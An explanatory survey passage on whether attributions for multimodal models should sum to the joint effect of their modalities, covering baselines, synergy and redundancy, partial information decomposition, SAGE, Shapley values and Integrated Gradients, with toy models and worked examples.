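# Faithful explanations of multimodal models: whether attributions should sum to the joint predictive power of the modalities

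## Background: multimodal models, attributions and four small examples

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input, or modality. Common modalities are images, text and audio, and a model that reads scanned documents may also treat the position of each word on the page as one. An explanation of a model's output is meant to show which parts of the input the output depended on. For example, someone auditing a system that reads chest X-rays will want to know whether it uses the X-ray. Explanation is harder with several modalities, because an answer can depend on the combination of a picture and a question rather than only on each separately. Researchers disagree about what a good explanation should look like in such cases, and in particular about whether the scores it gives to the separate inputs should add up to what the inputs achieve together.

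### How a model combines an image and a text

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, describe the usual construction. A network called a vision encoder converts the image into a sequence of visual tokens, which are vectors of numbers that each correspond roughly to one square patch. The model then projects these vectors into the space its language part uses to represent words. A Transformer decoder, the type of network behind text chatbots, processes the image and question tokens as a single sequence and generates the answer token by token. Any layer of the decoder can mix information from patches and words. For the question "Is there a baseball glove in the picture?" the decoder assigns one probability to "yes" and another to "no", and an explanation has to account for a number of this sort.

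An encoder such as CLIP writes no answer. It scores how well an image and a caption match. One network turns the image into a vector a, a separate network turns the caption into a vector b of the same length, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, write as

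f(image, text) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The two modalities are combined only in this last formula. It multiplies each coordinate of the image vector by the matching coordinate of the caption vector, so how much a patch contributes depends on the caption.

### Attributions

An attribution is a score for how much one input feature, or one whole modality, contributed to a model's output. An explainer is a method that produces attributions for a given model and input. Attributions are usually shown as a heatmap over patches for images and as highlighted words for text.

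Attribution scores depend on how finely one chooses to divide the input. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which compares 13 explainers on models for document understanding, adds up the scores of pixels into patches and those of word fragments into words, since readers can make more sense of a score for a word. It then corrects the totals for size. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours contains 768 numbers, as does the vector for a one-token word, so both keep their score. A word of three tokens has three times as many numbers, so its total is divided by three. This stops long words from looking important just because of their length. However, the scores no longer add up to their original total, which is a loss only if that total had a meaning.

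Scores for whole modalities are coarser. *Perceptual Score*, a method surveyed in *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), measures how performance changes when one modality is permuted across examples. *Which Modality Decides?* itself divides an image-text classifier's prediction into contributions from the image, the text and their interaction. So even for whole modalities, it is an open question whether two inputs should get two scores or three.

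Attributions for a single modality can mislead. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, imagines a model that predicts the sentiment of a spoken remark from its recording and transcript. The words are positive, but the tone is sarcastic, and the model predicts negative sentiment. An explainer that covers only the transcript would highlight the positive words and miss what caused the negative prediction.

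### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst combination may be a plausible explanation that is unfaithful, as when a judge reads an explanation of a model's prediction about reoffending and wrongly believes it gives the model's actual reasons. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could already tell how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will therefore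 be wrong about some inputs.

Suppose a medical vision-language model reports an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, and a heatmap of its attention (the internal weights that govern how much one token draws on another) highlights the heart, as one would expect. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether such heatmaps show which parts of the image matter. They covered each of 256 patches in turn with plain grey and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. For the base version of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, the correlation between the heatmap and the measured effects was −0.098 on one dataset and +0.061 on another. These correlations are small and differ in sign, so the safer reading is that the heatmap carries almost no information about which patches matter. Another model in the study, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer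 with and without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. Any heatmap over the X-ray misrepresents a model like that, even if it highlights the right anatomy.

### Baselines, masking and the value function

The grey fill is an example of a general procedure. To find out what an input contributes, researchers remove it and see how the output changes. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so researchers put a substitute in its place, called the baseline. The baseline may be a blurred or blank patch, or a padding token instead of a word.

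The procedure starts with a model output to explain, such as the probability of "yes", and a baseline for each modality. Masking keeps the inputs in a set S and replaces every other input with its baseline. The value function v(S) is the model's output on the masked input, so v(none) is the output with everything masked, and keeping every input gives the ordinary output. Baniecki and colleagues define v this way for CLIP, treating patches and words as a single set of inputs. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) also defines v this way for vision-language models, using an aggressively blurred or zero-padded image to represent "no image" and masked tokens to represent "no text".

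When a model has many inputs, computing v for every set S is infeasible. A common version of CLIP splits an image into 196 patches, so with a 30-token caption it has 226 inputs and about 10^68 possible sets. If each modality is treated as one input, there are only four values to compute: v(none), v(image), v(text) and v(both).

Measuring even four values takes some care. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), an evaluation of vision-language models in Polish, measures v(text) as accuracy when the image is deleted and the prompt is left unchanged. In a separate run, it deletes the question and keeps the image. However, multiple-choice items keep their answer options and yes/no items keep the instruction to answer yes or no, so "image alone" still includes a little text. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) drops the image for most models, but Molmo-7B-D returns an empty answer to every query without an image,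 so it is given a uniform grey one instead. Molmo's v(text) is therefore not quite the same quantity as the other models'.

The difference can be large. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) includes a task on possessive words and reports accuracy under several ways of taking the picture away:

| What replaces the picture | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
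| Nothing (no image) | 0.703 | 0.391 |
| An empty image | 0.633 | 0.422 |
| An unrelated image | 0.266 | 0.484 |

GPT-4o does far worse with an unrelated picture than with none, presumably because the unrelated picture supplies false evidence, while the other baselines supply little or none. For Llama-4-Scout, the order is reversed. So no fixed correction converts results under one baseline into results under another.

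A blank input does not guarantee a neutral prediction either. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave image classifiers inputs consisting only of baseline values. For most of the baselines they examined, the classifier still confidently predicted a class. Masked inputs can also look unlike anything in the training data, and with several modalities it is not obvious in advance which combination of baselines keeps this effect small. Saifullah and colleagues therefore list candidate baselines for each modality, form every combination, replace between 10% and 80% of the features at random and measure how the model performs.

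Every quantity computed from v depends on the choice of baseline. This includes most attributions, synergy and redundancy, and the results of deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add features in the order of their attributions. If attributions are to sum to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs), that total also changes whenever a different baseline changes v(no inputs).

### Synergy and redundancy

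Take two modalities and compare what they gain together with what each gains alone. The joint gain is v(both) − v(none). The separate gains are v(image) − v(none) and v(text) − v(none). Subtract the separate gains from the joint one and the result is

v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(none).

If this is positive, there is synergy, meaning that the inputs together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. If it is negative, there is redundancy, in the clearest case because either input would have been enough on its own. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) calls these complementary and substitutable evidence.

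The sign of the difference above can depend on the scale of the output. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) measures the effect of an image as a change in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of an answer. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are 0 with no input, 1 with either input alone and 2 with both. The difference is then zero. As probabilities, the same four values are 0.50, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88. The separate gains now sum to 0.46 against a joint gain of 0.38, so the same model counts as redundant.

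Redundancy also occurs inside one modality. When Lan and colleagues dropped 75% of the image tokens at random, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on yes/no questions about objects fell by only about 3%. Without any image it fell from 0.94 to 0.50, which is chance. The model needs the picture, then, but most patches can stand in for one another. (The vision encoder may already have spread information across tokens before the cut, though Lan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they blacked out parts of the image itself.)

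### Four small models

Real models have too many inputs to reason about exactly by hand, so four toy models with two inputs each show the distinct cases. In all four, v(none) = 0 and v(both) = 1. Subtracting v(none) from a real model's values and dividing by v(both) − v(none) puts them on the same scale, as long as v(both) and v(none) differ. For example, if the probability of an answer is 0.5 with neither input, 0.7 with the text alone and 0.9 with both, the rescaled v(text) is 0.5.

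| Model | v(none) | v(image) | v(text) | v(both) | Joint gain minus separate gains | Plain case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | A film's genre, from a poster score plus a plot score |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 (synergy) | A question that has no answer without the picture |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 (redundancy) | The same figures as a chart and as a written table |
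| Text-only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The colour of a banana, answered from the question |

The Additive model computes one score from a film's poster and another from its plot summary, and adds them. Each contributes half of the total, whether or not the other is present. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) classes mm-IMDb, a dataset that pairs film posters with plot summaries, as mixed because which input determines the genre varies from film to film. The four toy models therefore describe single decisions, and a real model may resemble Additive on one film and Text-only on another.

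An example of AND is answering "What colour is the car on the left?" about a picture of a street. The model needs both inputs, because the question contains no information about the car's colour and the picture doesn't show what is being asked. All of the output therefore appears when the second input is added, whichever input that is.

OR needs two versions of the same content. Suppose a user supplies sales figures as both a chart and a written table and asks for the best month. The request is never removed, so "text" here means the table. Either version is enough to answer. Ky and colleagues use this situation as a limiting case, with a model whose confidence stays at 1.0 when either modality is removed. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* points out that the benchmark IsoBench is redundant by construction, because it presents each problem in two equivalent forms. That redundancy is in the data,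 however, so a model that reads only the table would still be Text-only on every item.

In the Text-only case, the model answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana, even if the photograph shows a green one. LLaVA-RAD, with 99.1% agreement, comes close to this case. A model can fit the case and still answer wrongly, because v depends on the model's output rather than the correct answer. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) asked several models which of four things was visible in an image, but supplied no image. GPT-5 Thinking chose "a person's arm" and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a striped wall.

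OR and Text-only both have v(text) = 1, so an evaluation that removes only the image cannot distinguish them. Running the models without the question as well gives v(image), which differs between the two. The joint gain minus the separate gains also distinguishes them, but it is zero for both Text-only and Additive, even though Text-only ignores the image and Additive draws half its output from it.

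## What "joint predictive power" can mean

In his 2025 position paper, Agarwal asks that explanations capture "the model's predictive power when modalities are combined". He calls this synergistic faithfulness. He never states that the scores in an explanation must add up to a joint total, although his wording can suggest it. "Predictive power" is ambiguous. It can mean the change in a single output, the improvement in a model's performance over a dataset, or the information that the inputs carry about the correct label. These three measures can give conflicting results even when each input is a single 0 or 1.

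### Agarwal's case against separate explanations

Agarwal criticizes running one explainer on the image and another on the text, then showing the results side by side. He imagines a model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a patient's notes. The heatmap marks hazy areas of the lungs, and the text explainer highlights "cough". Both results look right because doctors associate these findings with pneumonia, but they could look the same whether the model combined the findings or ignored the X-ray because it had learned that "cough" often accompanies a pneumonia label. In his illustration of the problem, a clinician finds no sign of pneumonia on the X-ray, and the decision is traced to the phrase "common cold" in the report by an explanation computed over both inputs.

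This is a good argument against maps made in isolation, but a weaker one against giving each modality its own score. If the model ignores the X-ray, masking the X-ray while leaving the notes in place won't change the output. The image would therefore score zero on that test, and one score per modality would be enough to expose the shortcut. Agarwal's own notation allows separate scores, since he writes a multimodal explanation as a collection of one explanation per modality, with no separate term for the pair.

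He formalizes synergistic faithfulness as two tests for each modality. Keeping only the parts the explainer highlights should roughly preserve the output, and removing them should change it a lot. Neither test involves a sum. An explainer could multiply all its scores by ten and still pass, provided it highlighted the same parts.

A companion requirement, which Agarwal calls Granger modality influence, does concern size. Let Δf be the change in the output when a neutral reference replaces one modality, and ΔE the change in that modality's explanation. He requires constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0 such that, for all inputs,

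ΔE ≥ αΔf − β.

As written, this condition is only a lower bound, so it can catch an explainer understating a modality's role but not overstating it, though Agarwal says it prevents both. It also places no constraint on the scores in the OR model, where Δf is zero for both inputs, whereas a sum rule would require them to total 1. Requiring attributions to sum to the joint effect therefore adds a condition to Agarwal's, and anyone who does so has to say what the total is.

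### The change in one output

The simplest total is v(both) − v(none), the joint gain for one image and one text. Agarwal's inequalities also apply to individual inputs, because they compare the model's output on an input with its output on an altered copy.

Because v does not depend on the correct answer, this total also applies to wrong predictions. If a model calls a green banana yellow, an explanation of that answer should account for the whole joint gain. But "predictive" then means only that the inputs affect the model's prediction. Measuring whether they help the model answer correctly requires the labels.

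### The fall in loss over a dataset

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define predictive power through a loss, which is a penalty for predictions that are wrong or unsure. Let Y be the correct label and ℓ the loss. Let f_S be the model's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known, so that f_∅ is its average prediction with no inputs known. The predictive power of the inputs in S is then

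v_f(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)],

where X_S stands for the inputs in S and E for an average over the data. In words, it is how much the loss falls when the model goes from knowing nothing to knowing S. Their method, SAGE, divides v_f(all inputs) among the inputs using Shapley values, which average what an input adds over every order of adding the inputs. SAGE scores therefore sum to the total fall in loss.

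This total can differ in sign from the change in an output. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions and gives each answer a probability of 0.5 when it has no inputs. With both inputs, it gives its chosen answer 0.9, a rise of 0.4 on every question. If the loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, it is 1 without inputs. With both inputs, it falls to 0.15 on questions the model gets right and rises to 3.32 on those it gets wrong. The model has to be right more than about 73% of the time for its inputs to have positive predictive power. At 60% the total is −0.42, so scores that sum to it would be negative on balance, even though the probability of every chosen answer rose by 0.4.

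Covert and colleagues also define a "universal" predictive power, which replaces the given model with the best possible one for each set of inputs:

v(S) = min over constants ŷ of E[ℓ(ŷ, Y)] − min over models g of E[ℓ(g(X_S), Y)].

This formula does not include the model f, so v(S) is a property of the data. For an optimal classifier and the logarithmic loss, v_f(S) and v(S) both equal the information that the inputs in S carry about the label.

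*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, warns against using such scores to decide which inputs to collect. It cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who showed that the axioms behind Shapley values do not guarantee a good choice of features. For example, two identical inputs can each receive half the credit, even though dropping either one alone would not reduce predictive power.

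### Information about the label

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, which is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss. We can see how information combines across modalities in a simplified case where the image and the text are each one binary digit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a rule sets the label.

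Under the XOR rule the label is 1 when the two digits differ, and the digits are independent. Someone who sees a 1 in the image knows that the label is 1 if the text digit is 0, and 0 if the text digit is 1. The two cases are equally likely, so the image alone gives 0 bits about the label, as does the text alone. Together they determine the label and give 1 bit.

Under the copy rule, both digits equal the label. The image alone gives 1 bit, the text alone gives 1 bit, and both together still give 1 bit, because either one already determines the label. The sum of the separate amounts is too small for XOR (0 instead of 1) and too large for copy (2 instead of 1).

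Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, used both cases to introduce what is now called partial information decomposition. They split the joint information into a redundant part R that either input supplies, a unique part U for each input, and a synergistic part S that appears only when both are known. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) gives the relations for two modalities:

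I(image, text; Y) = R + U_image + U_text + S

I(image; Y) = R + U_image

I(text; Y) = R + U_text

Subtracting the last two lines from the first leaves S − R, the informational version of the joint gain minus the separate gains. This difference gives only the net of synergy and redundancy, so it can hide how much of each there is. One of Williams and Beer's examples, recast in medical terms, has three equally likely diagnoses, A, B and C. The X-ray shows only whether the diagnosis is C, and the notes show only whether it is B. Each input gives 0.92 bits and both together give 1.58, so the difference is −0.25, which looks like redundancy alone. By their measure there are 0.58 bits of redundancy, but also a third of a bit of synergy, because only the two inputs together can confirm A.

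Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, applied the decomposition to multimodal datasets using a definition by Bertschinger and colleagues. The definition considers every distribution that preserves the image-label and text-label relationships in the data but lets the relationship between image and text vary. Synergy is the actual joint information minus the smallest joint information across these distributions. For XOR, one of these distributions makes the image, text and label all independent, so the smallest joint information is 0 and the synergy is the full 1 bit.

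The table adds two more rules for independent digits. Under AND, the label is 1 only if both digits are 1, and under OR, it is 1 if at least one digit is 1. The splits for XOR, AND and OR are the exact values that Liang and colleagues list.

| Label rule | Image alone | Text alone | Both | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
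| AND | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 |

AND and OR have identical decompositions, although they were opposites as single decisions. This is because swapping every 0 and 1 turns one rule into the other, and information does not depend on how the values are labelled. The toy models instead cover a single step, from a baseline of two 0s to an input of two 1s. So decomposing a dataset cannot show whether the explanation of one decision is right.

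On real data, Liang and colleagues estimate that synergy makes up 75% of the joint information in VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, and 83% in CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes. High values make sense, since VQA 2.0 deliberately pairs the same question with pictures that call for different answers. The exact percentages deserve less trust, because in tests on synthetic data their two estimators identified the dominant kind of information but missed at least half the amount. For data with 0.58 bits of redundancy and nothing else, the redundancy estimates were 0.16 and 0.29 bits. For data with 0.56 bits of pure synergy, the synergy estimates were 0.14 and 0.15 bits.

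The relations also predict the effect of removing a modality. Removing the image loses I(image, text; Y) − I(text; Y), which equals U_image + S because redundancy cancels out. The experiments of Liang and colleagues fit this. Across their models, the drop in performance when a modality was missing correlated at 0.8 with that modality's unique information. Where unique information was close to zero, the drop still correlated at 0.73 with synergy, but only at 0.01 with redundancy. Removing one modality at a time therefore gives almost no information about redundancy.

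### The dispute over redundancy

The decomposition has four unknown parts but only three equations, so one part needs its own definition. For XOR and copy, the equations allow only the values in the table if no part may be negative. For AND, they allow any redundancy from 0 to 0.31 bits, and the synergy then ranges from 0.19 to 0.5 bits. The entries for AND and OR therefore depend on the definition that Liang and colleagues chose.

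Williams and Beer defined redundancy by finding, for each possible label, the smallest amount of information that any one input gives about it, and then averaging over the labels. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this measure does not fully capture the concept, because two inputs can give the same amount of information without giving the same information, and proposes a geometric replacement. Suppose the image and text digits are independent and the label is the pair of them, so that it has four possible values. Each digit halves the number of possible labels, so it always gives 1 bit of information about the label. The measure therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though the two inputs have nothing in common.

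The definition used by Liang and colleagues gives a redundancy of 0 in this case, which seems right for multimodal work. If an X-ray shows one fact, the notes show an unrelated fact and the label records both, few people would call the inputs redundant. But if the four labels are renamed A, B, C and D, it is no longer obvious that each input determines half of the label. Someone who thinks that renaming should never change an information measure may therefore doubt that the redundancy must be 0.

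*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches to the decomposition since 2010 and finds no consensus. It reports that critics say the definition Liang and colleagues use overstates redundancy, because it can inflate the correlation between the inputs. The definition also works for only two inputs, so it cannot handle a video with pictures, sound and subtitles as three modalities.

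A better definition may not settle the matter. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that, for three or more inputs, no measure can keep every part non-negative, be unaffected by renaming and also give independent inputs zero redundancy in the case above. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) describes a three-input system in which the parts fail to sum correctly under any measure that satisfies the other axioms and sums correctly for up to two inputs. So while the disagreement over two modalities is about how to split the total, not about the total itself, with three modalities people may have to give up a basic requirement to get parts that sum correctly.

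### A text-only model trained on redundant data

Under the copy rule, the image and the text each determine the label. Training could produce a model that outputs the text digit and never uses the image. The model would always be right on this data, so its accuracy would not show that it ignores the image. The data contain 1 bit of redundancy, but the model depends only on the text.

SAGE gives two different explanations of this model, depending on how one removes the text. By definition, SAGE fills in a missing input with values plausible given the known ones. If the image digit is 1, the text digit must be 1 as well, so the model still predicts correctly "from the image". Each input alone then has a predictive power of 1 bit and adds nothing once the other is present, so averaging over the two orders gives each a score of 0.5.

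The alternative is to replace the missing text with text drawn at random from the whole dataset. The average prediction from the image alone is then 0.5, which is no better than predicting without the image or the text.

| How the missing input is filled in | Image score | Text score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the known input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drawn at random from the dataset | 0 | 1 | 1 |

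Both explanations sum to 1 bit, so the sum condition can't be used to choose between them. Covert and colleagues prefer the inferred version in principle, but they use random draws in practice because inferring missing inputs is hard. They acknowledge that this changes what the scores mean. An input the model never uses always gets zero under random draws but can receive credit under the original definition. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticizes SAGE for giving that credit, since a feature can look important only because it is correlated with one the model uses.

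The same problem remains when predictions replace labels. Liang and colleagues also apply their decomposition to models, using each model's prediction in place of the correct label. The text-only model's prediction equals the text digit, which equals the image digit in every example, so the decomposition would again give 1 bit of redundancy and nothing unique to the text. To show that the model uses only the text, one has to break the link between the inputs, for instance by pairing each text with a random image. The same calculation then gives 1 bit unique to the text.

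Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, look inside the model instead. They decompose the information that its text and image embeddings (the vectors it uses internally) carry about its output embeddings. They then score each modality by its share of the unique information:

C_image = U_image / (U_image + U_text).

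For the LLaVA-1.5-7B model on a question-answering benchmark, this gives about 59% for text and 41% for images. The division makes the two numbers sum to 100% regardless of how the model uses its inputs. Amit and colleagues present the score as covering interactions as well as separate effects, but the formula leaves out both redundancy and synergy. For all four rules in the earlier table, the unique information is zero, so the score is undefined (0/0). They also check that the score splits evenly when the output is the product of two independent random numbers. Any score that treats the inputs alike would pass this check, so it does not show that the score handles interactions.

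### Faithful to the model, to the data or to neither

The two SAGE answers reflect an older disagreement about attributions in general. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both ways of filling in missing inputs are legitimate and that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model. Body mass index got no credit when they broke the correlations between features, but when they preserved them, it got some and the other features got less.

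Two further experiments show when each choice is useful. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants changed the features that an explanation ranked highest, and the model's estimate of their risk fell much further when the ranking ignored correlations. The test somewhat favored that ranking, since changing one feature and leaving the rest alone also ignores correlations. In the second, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' response to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the scores that respected correlations recovered more of the 40. Those scores suit someone looking for genes to study, who doesn't much care which of two correlated genes a particular model happened to use.

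For multimodal models, the same distinction separates two reasonable questions. An auditor asking whether a system uses the X-ray wants an explanation faithful to the model, so the image should get zero for the text-only model. If a hospital asks whether X-rays carry diagnostic information, it wants an explanation faithful to the data, and under the copy rule X-rays carry all of that information. An explanation can also be unfaithful to both the model and the data. In Agarwal's illustration, the heatmap marks the lungs although the model ignored the X-ray and the X-ray shows no pneumonia.

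An explanation that is faithful to the model has to separate the inputs, which creates combinations that never occur, such as an image digit of 1 with a text digit of 0. A model's behaviour on such pairs may tell us little about its behaviour on normal ones. GPT-4o did worse with an unrelated picture than with none, which suggests that mismatched pairs do more than remove information. But an explanation that avoids them will wrongly indicate that the text-only model uses the image, the mistake most audits are meant to catch.

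The methods in the rest of the debate differ in which total they use and in what their answers describe:

| Method | Total or effect measured | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal's keep and remove tests | Change in one output | The model |
| Baniecki and colleagues' interaction scores for CLIP | One image-caption similarity score | The model |
| *Which Modality Decides?* | One prediction | The model |
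| Ky and colleagues' synergy measure | Change in one output | The model |
| *Perceptual Score* | Performance over a dataset | The model |
| SAGE with random draws | Fall in loss over a dataset | The model |
| SAGE as Covert and colleagues define it | Fall in loss over a dataset | The model and the correlations in the data |
| Liang and colleagues, using correct labels | Information about the label | The data |
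| Liang and colleagues, using predictions | Information about the prediction | The model and the correlations in the data |
| Amit and colleagues | Information about output embeddings | The model and the correlations in the data |

Deletion and insertion tests also measure changes in the model's output, so they belong with the methods that describe the model. If the model uses only text, an explainer that gave the image half the credit would score lower on these tests, even though the data would justify that split.

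## The case for attributions that sum to the whole

Take the total to be the change in one output. The argument that attributions should sum to it then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What needs explaining is the change from the baseline, v(all inputs) − v(no inputs).
2. An explanation should credit all of this change and no more.
3. One can divide that credit among the single inputs.
4. So the scores of the single inputs must sum to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs).

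Under the first premise, an explanation is a comparison. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, phrase the question as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where f(x) is the output and E(f(x)) the model's average output. They object that the average may be an output no real case has. This objection applies to one baseline, and choosing another can avoid it. The second premise is that the scores should add up to the change in output. If they sum to less, some of the change is unexplained, and if they sum to more, something has been counted twice. The third premise is the contentious one, because in the AND model neither input has any effect alone.

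Game theorists call the requirement that attributions sum to the whole the efficiency axiom, and researchers who work with gradients call it completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the two as the same axiom.

### Shapley values

The best-known scores that satisfy the axiom are the Shapley values that SAGE uses. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953, for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

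φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the inputs in S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i, which makes the sum an average over all orders. Within any one order, the changes run from v(none) to v(all) without gaps, so they sum to the joint gain, and so do their averages.

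Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four axioms, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) lists:

- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to v(all) − v(none).
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always add the same amount get the same score.
- **Null player:** an input that never changes v gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, each score is the same weighted sum of the scores for those two.

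The proof starts with an AND of several inputs. Symmetry and efficiency require those inputs to share the credit equally, and any input outside the AND gets zero. Every value function with v(none) = 0 is a weighted sum of such ANDs, so linearity determines its attributions. For example, the OR model equals the image's own effect plus the text's own effect minus an AND of the two, so each input gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

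### Completeness for Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, reaches the same total by calculus. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x and gives input i the score

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

At each small step along the line from x′ to x, an input's score changes by the change in that input times the slope of the output with respect to it. Adding these products over all inputs gives the change in the output at that step. Over the whole line, these changes add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the scores do too, a property called completeness.

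A smooth version of AND is the product ab. Its slope with respect to a is b, which averages 0.5 as both inputs move together from 0 to 1, so each input gets 0.5. A smooth OR is a + b − ab. Its slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which also averages 0.5. These scores match the Shapley values, although Integrated Gradients never switches one input off while leaving the other on.

### What simpler counts add up to

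The appeal of the sum condition is easiest to see by comparison with two simpler scoring methods. One removes each input in turn and records how far the output falls, and the other supplies each input alone and records how far the output rises. Each cell in the table below gives the image score, the text score and their total.

| Model | Removing one at a time | Using each alone | Shapley values |
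|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| AND | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| OR | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Text-only | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Scoring each input by the output lost when it is removed gives a total of twice the joint gain for AND and zero for OR. Scoring each input by what it achieves alone gives zero for AND and twice the joint gain for OR. With two inputs, the removal total is the joint gain plus the synergy, and the total from using each input alone is the joint gain minus the synergy. Each input's Shapley value is the average of its two scores, so the errors cancel and the values sum to the joint gain.

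In real models, the accuracy lost by removing each modality can add up to more than the model's total accuracy. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) reports that LXMERT, an early vision-language model, answered 72.5% of questions correctly on the VQA benchmark. It scored 31% without the image and 8% without the question. These drops of 41.5 and 64.5 points sum to 106, so they can't be read as shares of the model's 72.5% accuracy.

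### Why the right sum is not enough

The additive, AND and OR models all receive attributions of 0.5 and 0.5, although they combine their inputs differently. The attributions have the correct sum for each model, but they can't be used to tell the models apart.

The condition is also weaker than the Shapley value. Suppose an explainer gives the film poster 0.9 and the plot summary 0.1 in the Additive model. These scores satisfy efficiency because they sum to 1, but they are wrong, since each input contributes half. Symmetry is the condition that rules them out. Any scores that don't sum to zero can also be rescaled to satisfy efficiency. If an explainer's scores sum to 40 and the joint gain is 1, dividing each score by 40 gives the right total without making the explanation any more faithful.

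Scores that satisfy all four axioms can still hide large differences between inputs. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies d independent inputs, each averaging zero. The expected output stays at zero until the last input is known, so every input gets an equal share of the output, f(x)/d, whatever its value. With inputs of 10 and 0.2, the output is 2 and each input gets 1.

So a correct sum is not sufficient for faithfulness. Whether it is necessary depends on what the scores are for.

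### Rankings and Banzhaf values

Many uses of attributions need only a ranking, such as finding the ten most important patches. Kwon and Zou (2022) argue in *WeightedSHAP* that efficiency is "not necessarily essential" for these uses, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. Alone, this argument justifies only rescaling Shapley values by a constant. The rescaled scores contain the same information, and dividing by the constant recovers the original values.

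Kwon and Zou's method, WeightedSHAP, goes further and changes how the features are ranked. It groups an input's contributions by how many other inputs are already present. Shapley values weight these groups equally, while WeightedSHAP chooses the weights that let the top-ranked features recover the model's prediction fastest. In a simulation with 100 correlated features, its total recovery error was 0.77, against 1.65 for Shapley values. It could not have done much worse than Shapley values, because it minimizes this error and can choose the Shapley weights. A test on fraud data is more informative because it used a different measure, how well the predictions separated the two classes (AUC, where 1 is perfect). WeightedSHAP's ranking reached an AUC of 0.995 with 14 features, and the Shapley ranking never reached that level.

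The Banzhaf value is an older alternative, originally a measure of voting power. It gives every set of other inputs the same weight:

β_i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) · Σ_S [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

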